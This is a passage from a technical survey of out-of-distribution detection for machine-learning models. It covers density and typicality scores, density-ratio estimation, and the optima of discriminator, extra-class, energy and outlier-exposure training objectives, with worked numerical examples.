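where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H(p) is the entropy, the mean of −log p under p. If the model is perfect, the second term is zero. For the narrow Gaussian the remaining terms are 0.318 − 0.693 = −0.375, so outliers have a higher log density on average even though the model has made no error. The divergences are the same in all coordinate systems, since each averages the logarithm of a ratio, but the difference in entropies is not.

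Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame estimation error. They think it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even in an infinite sample. If so, p_in is zero on SVHN images and a perfect density model would detect all of them. Their example shows that a small error is enough to make detection fail. In it, a million inliers are equally likely and 10,000 other inputs are impossible. A model that moves 1% of the probability onto the impossible inputs gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, compared with 0.00000099 for each inlier. Every outlier then ranks above every inlier, but the average log loss on inliers rises by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83. Training to maximise likelihood therefore does little to correct the error.

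Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes both densities positive everywhere, so they doubt that the two distributions are disjoint. In reply to the argument about coordinates, Zhang and colleagues point out that an input outside the support of p_in (the region where inliers can occur) stays outside under any invertible map. Both points are correct, because Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere and Zhang and colleagues do not. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the reversal in Glow could come from either source. But if the supports are disjoint, density has no special advantage, because any score that is higher everywhere on the support of p_in than outside it also separates inliers from outliers perfectly, even if it gives all inliers the same value.

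A better density model can also be a worse detector when the supports overlap. Zhang and colleagues treated a pretrained Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly. They trained a second model on 40,000 samples from the Glow model and used celebrity photographs as outliers. The true density had an AUROC of 0.96, while the second model, which fitted the inliers less well, reached 0.98.

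Kim and Yoon corrected the reversal by adding noise to the inputs. They first added Gaussian noise only to SVHN images, which raised the entropy of the outliers, and AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. In practice, the outliers are not identified in advance, so they used a network pretrained on a large image collection to compare each input's features with those of stored inliers, and added more noise to less similar inputs. Across ten pairs of datasets, this gave inliers the higher densities.

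The method performed about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, the image affects the flow's input only through the amount of noise, which depends only on feature similarity. The detector is therefore a noisy version of one that scores images by feature similarity. It will work if the outliers have unfamiliar features, which is another assumption about p_out.

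### Typicality tests

If some outliers have unusually high densities, a detector could reject inputs whose density is either too low or too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) develops such a test, which rejects x if −log p_in(x) is too far from its average over inliers.

High-dimensional geometry motivates typicality tests. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but almost all of its samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from it, because there is so little volume near the origin. Outliers with half the standard deviation lie about 28 from the origin, so a typicality test detects nearly all of them, while a density score gives nearly all of them higher values than the inliers.

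The test is less effective in one dimension. For N(0, 1), the average of −log p_in(x) corresponds to x² = 1, so the test rates inputs near −1 and 1 as most typical. It does better than the density score against the narrow outliers, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.295, though the optimum is 0.705. Against the broad outliers it does slightly worse, with 0.76 compared with 0.795.

Nalisnick and colleagues mostly tested batches of images from a single source, which is easier than judging one image at a time. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same distribution of densities as faces, so no test that uses only the density could separate them. With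 a different generative model, trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged 1% of 25-image batches of printed letters, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it flagged by mistake.

The typicality score depends only on the density, so it has an AUROC of 0.5 in Zhang and colleagues' example with flipped signs. It is also constant in any coordinates that make p_in flat. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss outliers whose typical set, the region containing nearly all of their samples, lies inside the model's.

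Zhang and colleagues also question why the typical set should define what counts as in-distribution. For example, if 100 independent bits each equal 1 with probability 0.75, typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is outside the typical set even though it is the most probable. Replacing one sequence in the set that has exactly 75 ones with the sequence of 100 ones keeps the set the same size but raises its total probability, since the added sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the one removed. So the typical set is not the best choice if the aim is a small set that contains nearly all inliers.

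Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend typicality, arguing that a failed density test does not show that the generative model is badly calibrated, because its typical set and its region of highest density may differ. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that typicality tests succeed because rejecting unusually high densities corrects the error when a model wrongly assigns high densities to outliers. On either account, a typicality test helps only if the outliers' densities differ from those of most inliers.

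### Choosing a natural representation

Another reply to the argument about coordinates is that some representations are more sensible than others, since few people would record an image in coordinates designed to mislead a detector. But pixel values come from a camera and a file format, and neither was designed for outlier detection.

Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with an artificial image. Nearly all of its pixels are shades close to black, spread over a large region of colour space. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and each of these colours occupies a much smaller region. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the white pixels, though rare, are so tightly concentrated that they have the same density as the near-black ones. Density and typicality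 therefore both flag only the grey pixels.

Järve and colleagues estimated density from a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. On CIFAR-10, their density score had an average AUROC of 0.873 against similar image sets and 0.917 against more distant ones, slightly below the best methods they compared, at 0.906 and 0.935. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it reached only 0.522 and 0.638, while a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.709 and 0.772. They suggest that their density model lacked the capacity for 200 classes. The results support using features on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a good representation did not make up for a poor density estimate.

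They also conjecture that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform. In one dimension, this transformation is u = F_out(x), where F_out(x) is the share of outliers below x. The outliers are then uniform between 0 and 1. Where p_out is positive, the derivative of F_out is p_out, so the inlier density in terms of u is p_in(x)/p_out(x), which is the density ratio. Density scoring is therefore optimal in these coordinates, but finding them requires knowing p_out, so choosing a representation for density scoring in effect means choosing an outlier distribution.

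### Ratios against a background model

If an outlier distribution is unavoidable, the engineer can choose one explicitly. The score is then p_in(x)/b(x), where b is a background distribution that stands in for p_out. Zhang and Wischik show that several apparent fixes for density scoring have this form. In one method, b is a second generative model trained on randomly perturbed inliers. In another, it is trained on a large collection of general images.

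A third method corrects for the complexity of an image. Generative models tend to give simple images high densities, so the method adds to log₂ p_in(x) the number of bits L(x) that a standard compressor needs to store the image. This lowers the scores of simple images relative to those of complex ones. The sum equals log₂[p_in(x) / 2^(−L(x))], which is, up to a constant, the log ratio of p_in(x) to a background density proportional to 2^(−L(x)). The method therefore assumes that outliers are mostly images that compress well.

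Changing coordinates does not affect the ratio once the background b is fixed, but the method for choosing b may depend on the coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values to make the background. Pixel values that are uniform in RGB are not uniform in HSV, so the same method gives a different background for each format.

They propose a score that avoids this by using the gradient of log q(x) with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how strongly the parameters would change if the model trained on x. A change of coordinates adds a term to log q(x) that does not involve the parameters, so the gradient stays the same. In their experiments, this score outperformed the typicality test for most combinations of model and dataset. But a score that is the same in all coordinates still scores some inputs highest, and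 it will miss outliers placed there. A ratio with the wrong background also fails. If b is the broad Gaussian and the outliers turn out to be narrow, AUROC is 0.295.

### Restricting the class of outliers

An engineer who can't specify p_out may still be able to rule out some possibilities. For instance, they may know that outliers never fall within the support of p_in. If they also knew that support exactly, rejecting everything outside it would separate inliers from outliers perfectly. In practice, the support has to be learned from a finite sample, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no algorithm can always do this from inliers alone.

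Learning becomes possible under additional assumptions, such as a minimum distance between the supports of inliers and outliers, or a limit on how abruptly the density of one of the two distributions can change. In both cases, an algorithm can reach any desired accuracy with enough inliers. If the inlier support also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of inliers always suffices for a given accuracy.

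These results explain how detectors can work without assuming a single p_out. The problem still depends on the representation, because an invertible map can shrink a gap or make a smooth density change abruptly. For example, a minimum distance between images of cats and images of unknown animals may be plausible in a classifier's features but not in pixels.

### A new class or a new style

People sometimes disagree about which inputs should count as outliers. A classifier of apple-leaf diseases might receive a photo of a disease absent from its training data, taken with the usual camera, or a photo of a familiar disease, taken with a new camera. Both photos differ from the training data, but the classifier cannot name the disease in the first and may still identify it correctly in the second.

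Suppose that each photograph gives two independent measurements, one affected only by the disease and the other only by the camera. Both follow N(0, 1) among inliers. An unknown disease raises the mean of the disease measurement to 3, and a new camera raises the mean of the camera measurement to 3. The best detector for unknown diseases uses only the disease measurement, so its AUROC is 0.983 against unknown diseases but 0.5 against photographs from the new camera. Scoring by inlier density gives an AUROC of 0.947 against either kind. That is a good compromise if both should be rejected, but if photographs from the new camera should be accepted, most of the detector's apparent successes are false alarms.

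Dauncey and colleagues count only inputs with a different meaning as outliers, which would include the unknown disease and exclude the new camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that detectors built on a classifier measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution. Zhang and Wischik think meaning is too hard to define rigorously, and prefer to treat the task as telling one distribution from another. They propose to define the meaning of the inliers as the features that the inliers have and the chosen outliers lack.

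Under this definition, the choice of outliers settles the dispute. The density ratio depends on signs of disease if the auxiliary outliers are leaves with other diseases photographed by the usual camera, and on the camera if they are leaves with the usual diseases photographed by other cameras. A detector that should accept the usual diseases from any camera needs inliers from several cameras, because p_in otherwise describes only images from the training camera.

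## Training objectives that recover the density ratio

Engineers usually have samples of inliers and outliers but no formula for either density. They can still learn the best ranking with an in-versus-out discriminator, a classifier with an extra class for outliers, or energy training, because the optima of all three are ranking-equivalent to the density ratio r(x). Outlier exposure with uniform labels leads to a different score, s3. In this section, p_out is the distribution of the training outliers, so the ranking is optimal only against test outliers from the same distribution.

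### An in-versus-out discriminator

A discriminator outputs q(x), its estimate of the probability that x is an inlier. The usual training loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes:

Mean_in[−log q(x)] + λ · Mean_out[−log(1 − q(x))],

where the means run over inliers and training outliers. At a single input x, inliers have target 1 and weight p_in(x), while outliers have target 0 and weight λ · p_out(x). The best prediction under cross-entropy is the weighted average target, which is

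p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)) = g(x).

The ideal discriminator therefore outputs the posterior score, s1, without estimating either density.

Most networks compute q from a single logit v as q = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The optimal logit is log(g/(1 − g)) = log r(x) − log λ. With inliers from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(2, 1), this equals 2 − 2x − log λ, so logistic regression with one slope and one intercept can represent it exactly. Changing λ from 1 to 1/99 moves the intercept from 2 to 6.6 but doesn't change the slope, so the ranking stays the same.

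The number of outliers in a training batch need not affect λ. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 128 inliers and 256 outliers per step, but averaged the loss over each group separately and gave the two averages equal weight, so λ was 1. If they had averaged over all 384 images together, λ would have been 2.

A discriminator trained on finite data only approximates g. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error for λ = 1. If the average loss over an equal mixture of inliers and outliers exceeds its minimum by δ, the average distance between q and g over that mixture is at most √(δ/2). For example, an excess of 0.02 limits the average error to 0.1. Errors on rare inputs can still be much larger, and a small error in g can produce a large error in r. With λ = 1, posteriors of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond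 to density ratios of 99 and 999.

### Other losses with the same optimum

The logistic loss is strictly proper, meaning that, whatever the true probability, predicting that probability gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction. Squared error is also strictly proper. Its expected value at x is g(1 − q)² + (1 − g)q², with derivative 2(q − g) in q, so its only minimum is at q = g. All strictly proper losses have this optimum, so they all give the same ideal ranking.

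Some losses apply to an unrestricted output v instead of a probability. The ranking survives if the best v is a strictly increasing function of g:

| Loss on an inlier | Loss on an outlier | Best v | g = 0.9 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: log(1 + e^(−v)) | log(1 + e^v) | log(g/(1 − g)) | 2.20 | −0.85 |
| Exponential: e^(−v) | e^v | ½ log(g/(1 − g)) | 1.10 | −0.42 |
| Squared hinge: max(0, 1 − v)² | max(0, 1 + v)² | 2g − 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
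| Hinge: max(0, 1 − v) | max(0, 1 + v) | 1 if g > ½, −1 if g < ½ | 1 | −1 |

*The hidden talents of logistic regression* gives the formulas that turn the first three outputs back into probabilities. For the squared hinge, the formula is (v + 1)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1. No such formula exists for the ordinary hinge loss, because its best output depends only on whether the posterior is above or below ½. In the two-Gaussian example with λ = 1, an ideal hinge discriminator has an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.921 for the other three.

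Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, show that training with essentially any loss suited to class probabilities also minimises a Bregman divergence to the true density ratio. For a convex function F, the Bregman divergence from an estimate r̂ to the true ratio r is

F(r) − F(r̂) − F′(r̂)(r − r̂),

which is the height of the curve F at r above its tangent line at r̂. If F is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only when r̂ = r.

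The choice of loss determines F, and therefore which errors are penalised most. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) gives a one-to-one correspondence between proper losses and these divergences. For the logistic loss with λ = 1, this gives F(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t). The penalty for a small error in the ratio is proportional to the second derivative of F, which is 1/(t(1 + t)). This is 9.1 at t = 0.1 and 0.0091 at t = 10, so the penalty for an error of 0.01 is 1,000 times as large at the lower ratio. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) criticises the logistic loss for favouring small ratios and constructs losses that favour large ones.

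This criticism matters less for detection, which depends only on how inputs are ranked and for which error in log r is a more natural measure than error in r. A small error ε in log r raises the expected logistic loss at x by about ½ · g(1 − g) · ε². The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 at r = 1, 0.083 at r = 0.1 and r = 10, and 0.001 at r = 1,000. The logistic loss therefore penalises ranking errors mainly among inputs that could plausibly be either inliers or outliers. If the outliers in the two-Gaussian example move to N(6, 1), the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers is at r ≈ 3,400, where ranking errors barely increase the training loss.

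### Dividing two fitted densities

Another way to obtain r is to fit one generative model to inliers and another to outliers, then divide their densities. If both models are perfect, their ratio is exactly r, so this method has the same ideal ranking as a discriminator.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) warns that dividing two estimates can amplify their errors. The danger is greatest for images. An error of 0.01 bits per dimension in a model's log density for a CIFAR image adds up to about 31 bits over 3,072 dimensions, which makes the density wrong by a factor of about 1.8 billion. The ratio is wrong by the same factor unless the other model has a similar error that cancels it. A discriminator avoids this problem because it doesn't have to learn features that inliers and outliers share.

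Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two approaches using CIFAR-10 images as inliers and copies with 10% of their pixels changed as training outliers. Against SVHN house numbers, the ratio of two generative models had an AUROC of 0.13 and the discriminator had 0.55. Against photographs of classrooms, the ratio had 0.89 and the discriminator 0.66. The original paper on the ratio method reported 0.931 on SVHN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues could not reproduce using the published code. House numbers and classrooms were in neither training set, so both methods had to extrapolate, and they did so differently even though they share an optimum.

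### Inputs that the training data rarely cover

Extrapolation is also a problem when inliers and outliers barely overlap. A discriminator can then separate the two samples almost perfectly with many different functions, most of which give poor estimates of r. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* calls this the density-chasm problem. Several recent estimators address it with a path of intermediate distributions p_t that runs from p_out at t = 0 to p_in at t = 1. The log ratio is then the total change in log density along the path:

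log r(x) = ∫ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

In the two-Gaussian example, one possible path is N(2 − 2t, 1). The integrand is −2(x − 2 + 2t), which integrates to 2 − 2x, as before. For images, a neural network has to learn the integrand, and earlier methods evaluated that network at many values of t for every input. The one-step method writes the integrand as a weighted sum of fixed functions of t. It computes their integrals in advance, so the network outputs only the weights and runs once per input. On tabular data, this cut inference time by a factor of up to 68 compared with methods that needed 75 evaluations.

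The supporting theory assumes that every density along the path stays above some positive constant, so it does not cover distributions with separate supports. A detector may not need the extra accuracy in that case, since any score that ranks every inlier above every outlier already has an AUROC of 1. Better ratio estimates are more useful when the distributions overlap enough that some inliers and outliers are hard to separate.

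*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the largest error over all inputs. This is stronger than Narasimhan and colleagues' bound on the average error, because it also limits errors on rare inputs. The theorem covers logistic regression with deep networks that have smooth activation functions, and extends to density estimates built from the learned ratio. But the bound includes a separate term for extrapolation error, so the guarantee is weak if the network extrapolates badly.

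Hölle and colleagues found that ordinary discriminators were overconfident in regions with little training data. Their network instead outputs two non-negative amounts of evidence, e_in and e_out, and estimates the inlier probability as

q = (e_in + 1) / (e_in + e_out + 2).

With no evidence either way, q is ½ and the estimated ratio is 1. With e_in = 98 and e_out = 0, q is 0.99 and the ratio is 99. The main term of their loss is the cross-entropy of q, whose optimum is still g. A second term penalises evidence for the wrong class, so the optimum of the whole objective can differ from g. In their experiments, this estimator consistently outperformed an ordinary discriminator. However, the default ratio of 1 is a choice that affects how a detector treats unfamiliar inputs. It will reject them if its threshold is above 1 and accept them if it is below.

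### An extra class for outliers

A classifier with an extra class trains with ordinary cross-entropy, and every outlier has the label K + 1.

The average target again gives the optimum. A fraction g(x) of the weight at x comes from inliers, which belong to class k with probability p(k|x, in). The remaining 1 − g(x) comes from outliers. The ideal classifier therefore outputs

- g(x) · p(k|x, in) for each known class k, and
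- 1 − g(x) for the extra class.

One minus the extra class's probability is g(x), the posterior score s1. The detector of Thulasidasan and colleagues ideally uses this score, so it ranks inputs exactly as r does. The largest known-class probability gives the product score s2, which generally ranks inputs differently.

Suppose g = 0.8 for a photograph and, if it is an inlier, it shows a cat with probability 0.75 and a dog with probability 0.25. The three outputs are then 0.6 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.2 for outlier. Dividing the first two by their sum recovers 0.75 and 0.25, so adding the outlier class removes no information about the known classes.

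At its optimum, a network with K class outputs and a separate discriminator output contains the same information as the extra-class model. Multiplying g by the class probabilities gives the extra-class model's outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that separate outputs have a practical advantage because the discriminator can also train on inliers without class labels. The extra-class loss cannot use these inliers directly, because it needs a known class as the target for each one.

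Dividing the outliers into several labelled classes does not change the ideal score either. If outlier class j has probability p(j|x, out) among outliers, its optimal output is (1 − g(x)) · p(j|x, out), and these outputs sum to 1 − g(x). Yet Bitterwolf and colleagues report that Roy and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar skin diseases improved greatly when it learned separate classes for the diseases among its training outliers. Since the optimum for those training outliers is the same, the gain must come from how the network learns or how it generalises to new diseases.

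### Energy training

The energy of the known classes' logits, E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), already plays a part in the extra-class model. A shift of all K + 1 logits can make the extra class's logit zero without changing any probability. The extra class's probability is then 1/(1 + e^(−E)), and since this equals 1 − g at the optimum,

−E(x) = log(g(x)/(1 − g(x))).

The negative energy of the known classes is thus the logit of an ideal discriminator.

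Liu and colleagues train the energy directly, without an extra class. They choose a lower margin m_in for inliers and a higher margin m_out for outliers, and add this penalty to the cross-entropy on inliers:

Mean_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + Mean_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²].

The two terms have equal weight, so λ = 1. The expected penalty at x is proportional to

g · max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − g) · max(0, m_out − E)².

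Suppose that 0 < g < 1. Below m_in, only the outlier term is positive, and raising E reduces it. Above m_out, only the inlier term is positive, and lowering E reduces it. The minimum must therefore lie between the margins, where the derivative is

2g(E − m_in) − 2(1 − g)(m_out − E).

Setting this to zero gives

E*(x) = g(x) · m_in + (1 − g(x)) · m_out.

The optimal energy E* is a weighted average of the two margins. Since m_in is lower than m_out, E* falls as g rises, so the score −E* gives the same ranking as r. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this.

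For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. (The main text of their paper swaps the candidate values for the two margins, but the appendix lists the chosen values correctly.) With these margins, an input with g = 0.9 has an optimal energy of 0.9 · (−23) + 0.1 · (−5) = −21.2, and one with g = 0.3 has an optimal energy of −10.4. Other margins would change these numbers but not their order.

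The penalty is the squared hinge loss from the table above, applied to a rescaled energy. Let v = (m_in + m_out − 2E)/(m_out − m_in), which is 1 at the inlier margin and −1 at the outlier margin. The penalty is then ((m_out − m_in)/2)² times the squared hinge loss of v. At E = −21.2, v is 0.8, and (v + 1)/2 recovers g = 0.9. Energy training therefore trains a discriminator whose output is a function of the class logits.

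The penalty does not conflict with classification at the optimum. Adding any number c to all K logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by c. The logits

z_k = log p(k|x, in) − E*(x)

therefore give the correct class probabilities and the optimal energy at once. For the same reason, the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, does not affect the optimum. It can still affect a real network, in which the two tasks share weights.

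If g is exactly 1, any energy at or below m_in is optimal, and if g is 0, any energy at or above m_out is optimal. This does not harm the ideal detector, but it allows extreme energies in practice. These are a problem for graph detectors that average each node's energy with those of its neighbours. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) points out that a single inlier with very low energy can lower the energies of its neighbours, including outliers. Averaging also changes the score, so the result for E* no longer applies.

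### The energy of an ordinary classifier

Liu and colleagues also use energy as a score for classifiers trained only on inliers with cross-entropy, a case the result above does not cover. Adding an arbitrary function c(x) to all logits shifts the energy at each input by −c(x) but leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Two optimal classifiers with identical class probabilities can therefore rank inputs by energy in opposite orders.

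Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of inliers. A gradient step on the logits shows when this is true. For an example of class y, a small step changes the energy by an amount proportional to

(p_1² + … + p_K²) − p_y.

If the predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, this is 0.82 − 0.9 = −0.08, so the energy falls. If the second class is correct, it is 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72, so the energy rises. When the classes occur 90% and 10% of the time, the average change is 0.9 · (−0.08) + 0.1 · 0.72 = 0. The loss therefore does not lower the energy on average once the predictions match these frequencies.

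"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" says that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs. One can define a density proportional to e^(−E(x)), but cross-entropy training does not fit it to the data. Energy can still be a useful score for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 33%, compared with 51% for the largest softmax probability. The explanation for this improvement must involve the network's architecture and training, because the optimum of the loss does not determine the energy.

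### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed system's own inputs include the outliers that it has to detect, but nobody has labelled them, and most of the inputs may be inliers. Let π be the share of inliers in this unlabelled sample. Its density is

p_mix(x) = π · p_in(x) + (1 − π) · p_out(x).

An engineer can train a discriminator to distinguish known inliers from this mixture, treating the whole mixture as outliers. With equal weights, the odds q/(1 − q) of the ideal discriminator are p_in/p_mix. Dividing the mixture formula by p_in and rearranging gives

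p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − π) / (1 − π),

which is the correction in Narasimhan and colleagues. Its left-hand side is 1/r(x).

The uncorrected ratio already ranks inputs correctly. If outliers are as common in use as in the sample, so that λ = (1 − π)/π, Bayes' rule gives g = π · p_in/p_mix. The uncorrected ratio is then g/π, which ranks inputs the same way as g because π is constant. This requires π < 1 and assumes that the inliers in the mixture follow p_in. If they come from a new camera, for example, the discriminator will also learn to detect the camera.

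Although the ranking survives, the contrast between inputs shrinks. Take one input with r = 9 and another with r = 1/9, so that their ratios differ by a factor of 81:

| Inlier share π | p_in/p_mix where r = 9 | p_in/p_mix where r = 1/9 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.111 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.122 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.556 | 1.98 |

When inliers make up 90% of the mixture, the ideal discriminator's outputs for the two inputs are 0.523 and 0.357, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 for clean outliers. All inputs with r above 9 get outputs between 0.523 and 0.526. The ideal discriminator still ranks these inputs perfectly, but a real one needs much more data to rank them reliably.

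Some shrinkage can be useful. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares one distribution with an equal mixture of itself and another, which corresponds to π = ½. The resulting ratio cannot exceed 2, so a neural network can estimate it more stably than an unbounded ratio.

The correction is unnecessary for AUROC, FPR95, or a threshold that accepts a fixed share of inliers. Following Katz-Samuels and colleagues, Narasimhan and colleagues explain that a detector accepting 95% of inliers accepts a share 0.95π + (1 − π)a of the mixture, where π is the share of inliers in the mixture and a is the share of outliers accepted. The first term is fixed, so minimising the accepted share of the mixture also minimises a.

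The correction matters when the detector uses the value of r and not just its rank. One example is the earlier threshold r < λ · b/a, where a and b are the losses from the two errors. Another is a rule that adds a term for novelty to a term for uncertainty about the class, since shrinking one term changes its weight relative to the other.

The correction requires an estimate of π. Narasimhan and colleagues use a set of inputs that are certainly inliers, meaning p_out is zero there. On these inputs p_mix/p_in equals π, so they estimate π by averaging the discriminator's estimate of p_mix/p_in over the set. They suggest choosing either prototypical inliers or a random sample of inliers, and use a random sample in their experiments.

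A random sample of inliers gives a correct estimate of π only if outliers never fall where inliers can occur. The average of p_mix/p_in over all inliers equals the share of the mixture that lies in the support of p_in. With two overlapping Gaussians, that share is 1 whatever the true π, so the correction divides by zero. Prototypical inliers are safer. For example, if inliers follow N(0, 1), outliers follow N(2, 1) and π = 0.9, then p_mix/p_in at x = −3 is 0.90003, which is very close to π.

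Small errors in the estimate of π can still matter when π is high. At π = 0.9, an input with r = 9 has p_mix/p_in = 0.911. If the engineer estimates π as 0.91, the corrected r is 81 instead of 9. An estimate of 0.92 makes the corrected p_out/p_in negative. Any estimate below 1 gives the same ranking by p_out/p_in, so an engineer who needs only a ranking is better off skipping the correction.

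## What uniform labels on outliers make a classifier estimate

Outlier exposure has no separate output for outliers, so the K class probabilities have to represent both which class an input belongs to and how familiar it is. At the optimum, each one combines the inlier posterior g(x) with the probability of its class, so the largest, s3, does not rank inputs in the same order as the density ratio r(x).

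### The optimum of the uniform-label loss

Let f_k(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

Mean_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · Mean_out[−(1/K) · (log f_1(x) + … + log f_K(x))],

where y is the inlier's label. They use λ = 0.5 for images and λ = 1 for text. Here λ is the outlier weight, so a value of 0.5 amounts to assuming that one input in three is an outlier.

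The best prediction at x is again the average target. The weights are the same as for a classifier with an extra class, g(x) for inliers and 1 − g(x) for outliers, but the outliers' target is now 1/K for every known class. The optimum is therefore

f_k(x) = g(x) · p(k|x, in) + (1 − g(x))/K.

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers.

If it is an inlier, the earlier photograph with g = 0.8 shows a cat with probability 0.75 and a dog with probability 0.25. With ten classes, the optimal outputs are 0.62 for cat, 0.22 for dog and 0.02 for each of the other eight.

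The term (1 − g)/K is the same for every class, so the most probable class stays the same wherever g is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that outlier exposure would hardly affect classification accuracy. At the optimum, no value of λ affects accuracy, so any loss must come from limited data, a limited model or incomplete training.

The largest output is the uniform-label score:

s3(x) = g(x) · m(x) + (1 − g(x))/K = g(x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K,

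where m(x) is the class confidence. The score ranges from 1/K, when the input is certainly an outlier or its class is a pure guess, to 1, when the input is certainly an inlier of a known class.

### Outliers with random labels

Suppose an engineer labels every outlier with one of the K classes, drawn uniformly at random, and then trains an ordinary classifier on inliers and outliers together. The probability that an input x has label k is then the f_k(x) above. So s3(x) is the expected accuracy on x when outliers have random labels. For the photograph of the cat, this accuracy is 62%. Real cats contribute 60 percentage points, and outliers randomly labeled "cat" contribute the other two.

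*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) uses random labels in this way, although its aim is to make classifiers more tolerant of mislabelled inliers. It draws a new label for each auxiliary input on every pass through the data, because a network can memorise random labels for a finite set of inputs. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so averaging the loss over these draws gives the uniform-label loss.

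Random and uniform labels also perform similarly in detection. *AOE* reports these values of FPR95, where near outliers resemble the inliers more than far outliers do:

| Inliers | Test outliers | Uniform labels | Random class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.8% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.7% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.8% | 51.2% |

Uniform labels do slightly better in three rows and random labels in the fourth, where results varied by two to three points between runs.

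No class is actually correct for an outlier. If every prediction on an outlier counts as an error, the expected accuracy is g · m, which is the product score s2. For the cat, it is 60%.

### Three scores that rank inputs differently

The product score is also the largest known-class probability of an ideal classifier with an extra class for outliers. It differs from the uniform-label score by

s3(x) − s2(x) = (1 − g(x))/K,

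which is at most 1/K. The difference is therefore no more than 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand. However, it varies between inputs, so it can still change their order. Here are the scores of four inputs with K = 10 and λ = 1:

| Input | g | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.367 |
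| D | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

Input B is probably an inlier, but its class is unclear. Input C is probably an outlier, but if it is an inlier, its class is almost certain. From most to least in-distribution, the posterior score s1 ranks A and B tied, then D, then C. The product score ranks them A, C, B, D, and the uniform-label score ranks them A, C, D, B. No two of these scores are ranking-equivalent.

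The differences can be large even when the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. Suppose that the four inputs are the only possible ones, with these frequencies:

| Input | Share of inliers | Share of outliers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| B | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 30% | 70% |
| D | 25% | 25% |

With λ = 1, these shares produce the values of g in the previous table. AUROC is 0.75 for s1, 0.50 for s2 and 0.45 for s3. A perfectly trained outlier-exposure model would thus do slightly worse than guessing on the outliers it trained on, mainly because it ranks C, which accounts for most of the outliers, above B. Still, s2 and s3 can each be optimal when misclassifying an inlier is also penalized.

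Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that s3 puts more emphasis on the classifier than s2 does, because it subtracts 1/K from the class confidence. For example, going from input B to input D multiplies g by 0.56 and m by 1.67, so s2 falls. But m − 1/K doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, which outweighs the lower g, so s3 rises.

They leave open whether s2 is ever fundamentally inferior to s3. For AUROC against the training outliers, it is not. For any two inputs a and b,

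s3(a) − s3(b) = s2(a) − s2(b) − (g(a) − g(b))/K.

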